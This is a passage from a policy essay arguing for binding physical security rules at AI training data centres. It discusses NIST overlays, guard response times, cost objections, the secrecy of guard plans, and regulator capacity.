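Developers who want to do better have trouble finding a standard to follow. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation examined widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several NIST publications. It concluded that they work well for the environments they were written for, which do not include AI training. For instance, they don't treat weights and checkpoints as a distinct kind of critical asset, and there is no common vocabulary for reporting their theft. Developers and data centre operators must either treat an AI site like any other data centre or improvise. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had similarly argued that AI data centres lacked a security effort of their own.

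The foundation recommends starting from an existing standard and adding an "overlay", a set of extra or stricter controls for one kind of site. It suggests using the high-impact set of controls in NIST's SP 800-53 as the base. This would save years of drafting and would work for physical security. The high-impact set already requires intrusion alarms and monitoring of the building. Round-the-clock guards are optional in SP 800-53, and each organisation decides how to respond to an alarm. An AI overlay could make the guards compulsory and require a response time based on the site's own barriers.

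The foundation's analysis covers only data centres with one owner and one tenant. The foundation reasonably chose this case to keep the problem manageable, but responsibility is hardest to assign in shared and leased buildings. An overlay written for a single owner would need another chapter before a developer could attach it to a lease.

### Should physical rules be binding?

A developer whose weights are stolen bears only part of the harm, because the thief can remove the model's restrictions and use it against people who never had a contract with the developer. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on physical security, especially if a rival spends less and releases its next model sooner. A binding rule would hold both companies to the same minimum. It could also apply to the data centre, so that a landlord couldn't use the lease to avoid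 it.

Another weakness of voluntary policies is that companies can change them when they become inconvenient. The European code and California's law limit this slightly by requiring companies to report or publish their plans. But neither sets a minimum level of guarding, and a badly protected company could comply with California's law by describing its cybersecurity honestly.

Section 1513 writes the objection of cost into law, but that objection is stronger against some measures than others. Guards for one site would add less than 0.5 per cent to the computing costs in the earlier example, and a police agreement takes mostly staff time. Shielding a hall or restricting who may work on a model costs far more. Thiergart argued that the strict division of information usual in secret government programmes would hurt productivity too much, that US security clearances take too long for the industry,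 and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside their machines. These are good reasons not to make SL5 compulsory immediately, but they don't justify leaving a site without a tested response to an alarm.

She suggested rewarding companies instead, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations once they reach a certain security level. Power is scarce enough that this might work faster than a fine. But an inspector would still have to verify the level before the reward is granted. A government should also be careful about which building regulations it waives, since some of them help people escape fires.

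The need for secrecy is a stronger argument against publishing security requirements than against regulating security. If a public rule required 12 guards at every site, attackers would know to bring more than 12 people. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by publishing the kind of attacker that sites must defend against but keeping the number secret. Californian developers may redact their frameworks to protect public safety or their own security, and the EU's AI Office receives reports that need not be made public. Both arrangements show that a regulator can check a plan without publishing it. However, if an agency held the guard plans for every frontier site, its files would become a target and it would need very good security.

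The agency would also need physical security specialists. Without them, it might approve a plan that looked good but had never been tested. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and that unit has to assess biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks as well as security.

The hardest objection to answer is that standards would come too early. NIST hasn't published its work on perimeters and buildings, the SL5 draft leaves basic design questions open, and the right protection may change with the next generation of hardware. If a legislature copied the 5-minute limit for classified papers into an AI statute, companies might spend money meeting a limit that doesn't suit their sites. Once they had built to meet it, they would resist changes to the rule. The EU drafters saw this danger and recommended reviewing the code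 regularly, for example every two years.

A rule could leave the number of minutes open and require each site to calculate how long its barriers would delay an intruder, show that enough responders would arrive in that time, and test the claim in an exercise. The rule would still work if better hardware changed the calculation. CIP-014 already requires owners of electricity substations to write site-specific security plans, though it doesn't require a response time. An AI rule could add one, along with a written police agreement or proof that the police had refused. It could also make whoever controls the building responsible for the guards, and bar the developer from keeping weights there until both had signed the plan.
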